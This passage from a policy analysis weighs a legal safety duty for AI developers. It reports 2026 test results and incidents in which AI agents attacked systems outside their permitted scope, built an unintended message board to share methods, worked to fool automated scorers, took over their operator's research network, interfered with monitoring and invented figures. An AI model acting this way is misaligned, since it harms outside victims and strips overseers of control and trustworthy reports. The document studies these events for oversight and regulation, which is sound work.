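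AISI then tightened its instructions, telling the model that the exercise covered only a listed set of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An engineer at Marlpit could easily recreate that condition by setting up a similar reply to keep agents from sitting idle overnight.

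OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face break-in to test whether a model would go beyond its permitted targets when given a hard or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

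Both sets of results could be correct, because a developer may fix the failure it studied while a similar one still occurs in a different scenario. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's 0% result would have had no reason to ask for more safeguards. With only AISI's 29.2%, the regulator might have thought Astra was worse than its predecessor in every way.

### What makes an attack more or less likely

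In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examined the July runs by restarting different models from the same point in the record to see what they would do next. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

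The researchers then edited the model's working notes, before the attack started, to warn that its actions could harm real people. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the share of replays in which Mythos 5 attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, though, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum": after several steps, the model has recorded the plan as sound in its progress notes, and later signs of harm have little effect.

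AISI's researchers got a bleaker result from a similar experiment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In another part of the experiment, they asked Mythos 5 directly whether going ahead would do harm, and it frequently attacked in situations where its answer was yes. They found similar results in other developers' models.

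The two teams may have reached different conclusions because they edited different texts at different stages. Anthropic's warning came before the attack began. If AISI's summary described a plan already under way, the model's tendency to continue that plan would explain much of the difference. The wording may also matter, since Anthropic's edit warned of harm and AISI's stated a fact about the target.

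Some models respond better to information about permission. When Anthropic replayed an incident involving Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

Clear instructions and early warnings are easy to add and sometimes work well, so a sensible developer would use them. But Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI had narrowed its instructions, and Mythos 5 hardly ever stopped once it had started. A legal duty that a developer could satisfy by writing a better prompt would therefore be weak. Limits on permissions and an outside means of stopping the agent don't depend on how a model responds to a warning.

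### Whether the scenarios are contrived

The obvious criticism of all these experiments is that the researchers designed the scenarios to produce bad behavior, so the results reflect the scenarios more than the models. In real use, an AI system would rarely find evidence in its inbox that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In the hacking tests, AISI told the models to attack something, removed the filters that would normally stop them, and in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. A model might also reasonably treat everything it encounters in an exercise as part of the exercise.

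The experimenters accept some of this criticism. AISI wrote that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour". In the LessWrong discussion of *Agentic Misalignment*, a member of the research team called one reader's criticism broadly right, but added that models might "eagerly take unethical actions" in scenarios the team hadn't yet tried.

The researchers' main defence is that a stress test is supposed to be extreme. The 2025 team wanted to find risky behaviour before it caused real harm, so it could not wait for a natural example. The July runs also happen to avoid part of the criticism, because AISI staged the network and the task but not the maintainer, who was a stranger looking after a real project.

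It is harder to settle whether the agents thought everything was simulated, and in August AISI was not certain what they had recognised. The later experiments weaken this claim as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. In a separate case, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from an incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the agent had been while pursuing its task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

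That seems right for a law worded around what a system does, because the malicious code was equally dangerous to the maintainer whatever the agent believed about him. But the critics still have a point about predicting behaviour elsewhere, since a model that attacks only when it thinks it is in a game would be less dangerous in an office. The same doubt applies to good results, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

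### From a test to ordinary use

The rates vary so much between tests that none of them can serve as an estimate for ordinary work. The table also includes a result from a hacking exercise that Anthropic designed in September to be solvable only by going outside the permitted scope.

| Test | What the testers counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Runs with any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5: 21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3%; five others: 0% |
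| AISI simulation, via Help Net Security, September | Completed attacks outside the scope | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: 0% |
| OpenAI, September | Going beyond permitted targets | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Anthropic, September | Severely harmful actions | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Anthropic replays, via Kumari, October | Attacks begun from a set point | Mythos 5: 83%; three others: 0–13% |

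GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 3% of runs in one test and 48% in another. The testers counted different things, and nobody knows which test most resembles two months of work on Marlpit's research code. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. The hacking tests ran without the filters that protect released products, so they are evidence that a model needs safeguards but little evidence of whether the usual safeguards would have failed.

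Small experiments can't rule out rare failures either. Suppose that each of Marlpit's two thousand agents finishes one task a day for 60 days, and that an agent attacks an outsider once in every 10,000 tasks. Marlpit would then cause about 12 attacks in 120,000 tasks. If the attack rate were the same in testing, a tester who ran 122 trials would have about a 99% chance of seeing none. To find a failure that rare, someone would have to search records of the agents' actual work.

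## Incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control

Most evidence about what agents do to systems outside prepared experiments comes from a handful of incidents in 2026. These incidents are best treated like medical case reports, which can show that a disease exists and how it developed in one patient, but not how many people have it.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each published an account of it.

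### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training, well before the break-in. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break out and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a file about proteins and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. As more agents found the notes and added their own, they created a message board that OpenAI hadn't intended.

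On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed this access and the message board. A month later agents in a hacking test took administrator control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, 27 June, and staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents continued until the service crashed on 4 July.

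Staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### The break-in

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must exploit a flaw in software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. It had switched off its usual hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning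 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up a new board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they thought the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check into the scorer, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

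About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. One organised much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Roughly 700 later attacked Hugging Face, which they suspected of holding material about the test. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded they mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

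Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent the first two days preparing on other companies' services. On Saturday 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also took passwords and keys and downloaded four private collections of source code.

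The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It cut off the agents' access, on 13 July according to the blogger Dubach. On 16 July the company announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

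OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only because agents were also attacking its own systems. An alarm on 19 July led staff to another ExploitGym run, in which agents had gained control of machines in OpenAI's research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies found that these matched credentials stolen in the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the connection promptly once it knew, but it found out 11 days after the first recovered action and nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet without permission.

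The delay in identifying the attacker weakens the case for relying on lawsuits. Hugging Face is a technology company with specialists and a log of more than 17,000 events, yet it couldn't name the attacker when it disclosed the attack. It might have done so eventually, since its investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but a hospital would have been much less likely to succeed.

Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves. A law requiring such filters would therefore need some provision for people responding to an attack.

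### How far the accounts can be trusted

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI. The main outside check is the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, too many and too long to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

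OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, or try to confirm the claims in its report. This is a more serious limit for anyone considering a legal duty. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has since said that a full inquiry would involve checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would deal with the cause, and that it could take months.

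### Other cases, and how long they stayed private

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September, along with a framework for reporting such incidents. Some did not involve hacking tests. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found someone's exposed access key and used it without permission, but still failed to get the figures and made some up. Another model had correctly listed the large lakes it was asked about but needed a source to cite, so it posted its own file online and cited it.

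Other cases became public because outsiders found them. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

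Other developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Meta has said that its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and another developer, Moonshot AI, all disclosed their incidents months after they happened.

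| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model posts a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | No known victim |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | From April 2026 | By late July | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI: hijacked German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before September | Early September, by Reuters | The wiki's owners |
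| OpenAI: model uses an exposed access key | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May | 16 September | The key's owner |
| OpenAI: agents in training reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | Around 26 May | August | Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents used |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, and users of two other services |
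| OpenAI: takeover of its own research systems | 19 July 2026 | 19 July | August | OpenAI |

OpenAI disclosed fastest in the one case where a victim had already gone public. The cases are too few to prove a pattern, but one would expect this when disclosure is voluntary and embarrassing.

A duty to report would shorten only part of the delay. The file about lakes stayed private for about 11 months, and for roughly seven of those OpenAI itself hadn't discovered the incident. A reporting deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident, so it does little unless the developer must also monitor its agents.

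### California's count

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more incidents than OpenAI has made public, and more than outside researchers have found.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found. In the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. He did not dispute the number in either statement.

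It isn't clear what the 80 incidents are. The state calls them losses of control, while Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling them "known incidents". One incident could be a model posting a file online or 700 agents attacking a company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent either, because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

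No one outside OpenAI knows how many runs the 80 came from. If there were two million runs and OpenAI caught every failure, the rate would be one in 25,000. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's warning that its published cases don't show how often misalignment occurs. Even for the Hugging Face attack, where the numbers are unusually good, the rate depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but more than half of those that used the message board.

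No public report attributes a death or a billion-dollar loss to any of these incidents. In one of the more serious allegations involving outsiders, California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that agents got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The incidents are direct evidence of break-ins and of operators losing track of their agents. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, which depends on the further argument that the same failure in a more capable system would do far more damage.

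### Rogue agents or a badly built test

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how to interpret them. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, humans are to blame for what the agents did.

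SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the lessons of the incident are not new, chiefly to isolate whatever runs code and to monitor credentials. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI has also used the phrase "warning shot", although its technical report attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

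Good evidence supports the milder reading. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something. When it later repeated the test in preliminary trials with the instructions and software from its coding product, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders.

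A badly built test explains only part of the behaviour. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that the models "were not told to leave the building", and Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The agents that misbehaved in May were working on tasks that didn't involve hacking. One was filling in a spreadsheet and another was looking for a file about proteins. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing had increased during training, where agents were sometimes rewarded for it. A better test would have given the agents less reason to break out in July, but they would still have tended to cheat and probe.

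The agents also turned on their operator, OpenAI, by taking over parts of its research network. They apparently did so to complete the tasks OpenAI had given them, and the reports contain no sign of a grudge or a plan for independence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had interfered with its monitoring.

Either reading supports a legal duty. If the agents have learned to ignore limits, developers need safeguards against them. If the attack was as foreseeable as Bonta claims, OpenAI could have taken precautions and didn't, which is the usual reason for requiring them. The milder reading, however, favours ordinary security measures over anything as drastic as a licence.

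### The missing safeguards

According to OpenAI's report, the company had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research runs such as this test. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

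The sandbox depended too heavily on one shared service, so agents that took control of it could escape. Staff had no company-wide tool for halting every run of a given test, and OpenAI was still building one in August. It was also not clear enough who could order a halt, or when. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

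Whether a law would have supplied these safeguards depends on what it required. A rule that only required developers to keep agents in a sandbox would have changed nothing, because OpenAI had one and thought it was secure. An inspector with a checklist would probably have passed it. A rule that tested shutdown performance would have been more useful, since a drill would have shown that staff couldn't quickly stop every run. But even a perfect off-switch wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because the people on call saw no reason to use one.

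A rule about when to stop would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. It could have required the operator to halt a test once agents broke out of it or seized control of a system, and to resume only after understanding how they did it and what else they had been doing. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service. It restarted testing two days later without understanding the importance of the message board, and the runs that followed led to the attack. A management-based rule would have required a halt only if OpenAI had written such a trigger into its own plan, and OpenAI added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan only after the attack.

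A duty to report might have helped too. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face users' credentials without permission. If OpenAI had looked into what its agents were doing online and had been obliged to tell the company affected, Hugging Face would have had about six weeks' warning. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity led to the July break-in, so the warning might not have prevented it. But Hugging Face would at least have had a good idea whom to contact on 13 July.

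## What developers have done without a legal duty

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published plans for managing dangerous AI before their agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. The records of these and other developers are the best evidence of whether companies will do enough without a legal duty.

### How a safety framework works

Suppose Marlpit writes a safety framework. It picks the disasters it worries about, such as a customer using its model to make a biological weapon, and works out how each could happen. For each disaster, it sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which a model could plausibly bring it about. It then tests its models against these thresholds during training and before release. If a model reaches one, Marlpit must have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back. The framework also sets out who makes these decisions and how Marlpit may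 change the rules.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight say when they would stop developing a model. METR counted an element as present even if the commitment was weak, so xAI gets credit for thresholds that it says it "may utilize".

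The three best-known frameworks differ in what they promise. Anthropic's is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer and version | Thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one | Place of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Four capability thresholds | Anthropic's planned safeguards, listed beside stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry | One of the four thresholds |
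| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | No threshold of its own |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (2025), via METR | Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Safeguards, and conditions for halting release or development | A set of levels of its own |

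OpenAI's two levels help explain why its framework didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI promises safeguards against severe harm during development only for models that reach the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. For models below that level, it promises "appropriate security controls" during development. The break-in happened in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical for hacking until September, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. A company can therefore follow its framework and still cause harm if it sets the threshold too high.

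### The vaguest promises

Of the twelve companies METR compared, eleven name chemical or biological weapons among the dangers they plan for. Only three (Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver) name misalignment or loss of control. Several others cover related dangers, such as models that copy themselves or automate AI research. Anthropic has added a misalignment threshold since the comparison.

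Even so, Anthropic's promises about misalignment are much less specific than its promises about misuse, and they mostly concern disclosure. For a model that could help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as its original ones, control who is exempt from them, and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. For a misaligned model that people rely on heavily, it promises to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring, and the overall risk in its regular reports.

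Anthropic plans to do more for models that could automate AI research. It intends to keep central logs of all critical development work, search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' tendencies systematically. Much of this comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

The misalignment threshold is also very high, since it concerns sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during the British tests was far below that threshold. A legal duty meant to prevent such attacks would need a much lower one.

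Critics have found the same weakness at OpenAI. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". One complaint was that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' view. In August 2026 it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

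Some of the vagueness is understandable, because misalignment is harder to test for than misuse. A company can test a filter against misuse by hiring people to try to get past it, but models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests for misalignment, as Anthropic points out.

Protection of weights is easier to specify, and Anthropic measures it partly against a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, is probably the hardest to promise because developers can commit to effort but not to a discovery. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had achieved two of its roadmap goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. Both goals were easy to check, but achieving them didn't show that any model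 was safer.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

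A company with a zero may still protect its weights well without saying so, but the public has no way of knowing whether it kept its promise.

The next large set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find frameworks from only 12 of the 20. The missing frameworks are a clearer failure than the zeros for security, because the companies had specifically promised to publish them.

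Companies that publish a framework mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems plausible for a three-day delay. It also changed the policy, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and acknowledging that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

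Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting lapses that no outsider would have noticed. Under a legal duty, though, Marlpit would have to persuade a regulator before it could respond to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the most important promise in the original version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

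Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said competition kept it from committing to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

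Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so.

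Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, in which no team gains by being more careful alone, supports part of this reasoning. But the calculated chance of disaster was lower with only one regulated team than with none. Anthropic's argument depends on the loss of a careful company's research and influence, which the model leaves out. That loss could be large, but Anthropic had no experience of it to draw on, and wrote in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

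OpenAI had allowed for a similar exception ten months earlier. It had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model under its 2025 framework if a competitor had already released a similar one.

These changes weaken the case for relying on voluntary promises. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite the pledge. Anthropic itself concludes that it would probably be best for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. One can doubt its motives, but any company that tried to be careful alone would face the same problem.

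### The pauses of 2026

Despite these weaker promises, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 that they could have continued.

| When | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back Mythos | No publicly known incident |
| July | OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
| July and August | OpenAI stopped some research work, paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
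| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| September | OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days | An agent in training got past limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next model until January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

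OpenAI's summer pauses came after harm. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure in limited internal use. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs were still on hold in mid-August.

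OpenAI responded better in September than it had in early July, when it resumed testing within days of discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. When an agent got limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days, although there was no known victim. That suggests it had learned something, though it was also under much closer scrutiny by then, California having sued it four days before.

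OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example on record of a framework working as intended. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI shelved the release planned for October. OpenAI acted before a release could cause harm, but it did so after a summer of incidents, and nobody can say whether it would have made the same choice a year earlier.

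The White House Accord of 29 September also followed the incidents. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, so like the commitments of 2023, it depends on the companies' willingness to keep it. It is too recent to have much of a record.

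### A delay that outsiders couldn't see

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for voluntary restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes the delay, which Amodei announced in an essay. Anthropic put off the main stage of training by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

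Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also set itself a rule to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on more capable successors. These measures cost money, and no American law required them.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more critical. It argues that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic released new models in September and November while calling for a slower pace. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

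The same critic still accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. In October the company had told prospective investors, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it had chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month. He trusts that statement more than the essay because a company that lies in such a document faces legal liability. This is a good argument for at least a legal duty to disclose information about safeguards. Marlpit might be just as honest without that duty, but outsiders would have more reason to believe it with one.

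The timing doesn't establish Anthropic's motives. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, in a year when governments were considering new rules. But it had held Mythos back long before the summer's incidents became public. Amodei later said that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a several-month lead.

Dario Amodei argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that recruits may praise the practice mainly to fit in, and that Anthropic still encourages others to race by racing itself. Competition for staff also works best for practices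 that recruits can see and care about, and few engineers are likely to choose an employer because of how it logs its agents' work.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both say they want common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't suffer commercially. But the two companies' restraint so far has lasted weeks or months, and neither has shown what it would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it.

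### Effects on other safety work

A legal duty would change how a company divides its money and attention, and could help its safety staff. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At Marlpit, that would mean one extra machine for every five that run agents. A safety manager who asks for those machines a month before a launch may well lose to the sales department. She has a much better chance if the company can't legally run its agents without them.

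Anthropic uses public goals for a similar purpose. It says that safety work needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from other teams, and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Publishing the goals puts pressure on the company to meet them. A law would add more pressure, and managers couldn't quietly remove the goals.

A legal duty could also give employees something definite to report. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but the usefulness of this channel depends on what the policy commits the company to do. Since February, an employee who thinks Anthropic is training a model without adequate safeguards can raise the concern, but may no longer be able to say that the company is breaking its policy.

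A legal duty could take staff away from research, because few people understand AI agents well enough to write a compliance report, and they are often the people who would otherwise be studying them. Anthropic saw a small example of this under its first policy, which required comprehensive testing every three months. It later found that the schedule made teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. That deadline was voluntary, and a legal one with fines would probably have the same effect.

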